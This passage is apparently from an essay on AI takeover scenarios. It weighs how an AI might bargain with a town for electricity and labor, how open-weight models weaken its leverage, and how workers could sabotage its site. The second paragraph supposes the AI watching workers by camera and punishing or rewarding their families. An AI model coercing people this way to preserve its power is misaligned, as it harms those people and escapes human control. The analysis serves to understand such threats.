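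If the AI was the only source of expert help, it could offer advice, designs or medical care in return for electricity and labor. Open-weight models would weaken its position, because a town could get much of the same help from a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that made no demands. The AI would have more to bargain with if it was much better than any open model, or if it also controlled something scarce, such as food, weapons or a radio network.

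An AI's human helpers would also have power over it. Running a site takes the cooperation of dozens of people, any one of whom could sabotage it by opening a circuit breaker or cutting a cooling pipe. If each of the 60 workers had an independent 1 percent chance of deciding to do so each year, the chance of at least one attempt within a year would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. The AI could watch workers through cameras and punish or reward their families, but without capable robots it would need other people to enforce its orders.
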